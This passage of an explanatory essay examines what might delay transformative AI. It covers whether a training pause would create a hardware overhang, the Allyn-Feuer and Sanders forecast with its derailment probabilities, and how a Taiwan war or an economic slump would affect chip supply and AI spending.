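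AI Impacts suggests several reasons why overhangs are rare. Governments seldom lift a ban completely, and the rules on recombinant DNA stayed stricter after the pause than before. Investors and talented people leave a field that may not reopen. A technology's components may also improve more slowly if a ban removes their main customers. A ban on AI could slow chip development in this way because AI companies buy a large share of the most advanced chips, whereas racing cars were a negligible part of the market for jet engines.

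The last reason is weaker for a ban that covers only training, because companies would still want better chips to run the models they already have. The search also had few suitable cases to examine, because outside events rarely stop a technology while its components keep improving. Finding no clear overhang in those cases does not show that one is unlikely for AI.

The risk depends on what the pause covers. If it stopped research and the growth in chips as well as training, developers would have no new research or extra chips to help them catch up afterward, and AI would be delayed by the full two years. A government could also end a pause gradually by raising the limit on training in steps.

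### War, slumps and a forecast from 2023

Events that have nothing to do with AI policy could delay it too. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders (2023), in *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely*, tried to put numbers on them. They asked whether AI would be able to do nearly all valuable human work for less than $25 an hour by 2043. They listed ten things that would all have to happen. Five were technical, such as inventing the algorithms (60%) and getting running costs low enough (16%). The other five were derailments that the world would have to avoid:

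| Possible derailment | Chance of avoiding it |
|---|---|
| Regulation | 70% |
| AI that advises people to slow down, or otherwise causes delay | 90% |
| War, such as a Chinese invasion of Taiwan | 70% |
| Pandemic | 90% |
| Severe depression | 95% |

Multiplying the last five gives a 38% chance of avoiding them all. The chance of completing all the technical steps is about 1%, so the overall chance is 0.4%.

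Multiplying probabilities like this is often a mistake, because it treats related events as independent. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders tried to avoid this by estimating the chance of each step on the assumption that the earlier ones had succeeded. This makes the arithmetic correct, but it is hard to fully imagine a world in which those steps have succeeded. AI good enough to pass the first steps might help a great deal with designing chips and robots. Raising the probability of each of the five technical steps to 80%, while leaving the chances of war and regulation unchanged, would raise the final estimate from 0.4% to 12%.

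The forecast still has 16 years to run. None of the five events had derailed AI by December 2026, and METR's findings suggest that progress has sped up. But this is only weak evidence about the derailment estimates. If the risks were spread evenly over the 20 years, the chance of getting this far without a derailment was about 84%. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders expected most of the danger to come later, as governments and rival countries reacted to more powerful AI.

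#### What a war or a slump would do

Taiwan makes most of the world's advanced AI chips. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders thought that sanctions after an invasion could stop most production even without a wider war. Existing chips would keep working, so the effect would resemble a freeze on compute. Each year without growth in training compute would delay AI by about five months, as long as methods kept improving sixfold a year. But replacing the lost factories could take many years, and methods would probably improve more slowly as old chips failed. War can also speed up a technology that armies want, as it did with jet engines, and a government at war might give AI companies more money and fewer rules.

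A financial slump would delay AI mainly by limiting spending. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders assumed that a depression comes about once in 200 years, which gives a 10% chance in 20 years, and that half of such depressions would delay AI past 2043. A milder slump is much more likely and could still stop spending on chips from growing, which adds 1.2 years in the table above. A slump would not necessarily stop research. The economic historian Alexander Field argues in *A Great Leap Forward* (2011) that American technology advanced unusually fast during the Depression of the 1930s, though researchers then did not need ever larger computers to test their ideas.

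Other forecasters in 2023 thought regulation less likely to be decisive. In *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*, Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu considered nine reasons, including regulation, why AI might not cause extremely fast economic growth. They judged most of them unlikely to prevent it, but listed the strength of governments' response among the main open questions. They wrote before a serious political movement to slow AI existed. Neither the United States nor China has since limited how much computing a company may use to train a model, so their view remains untested.
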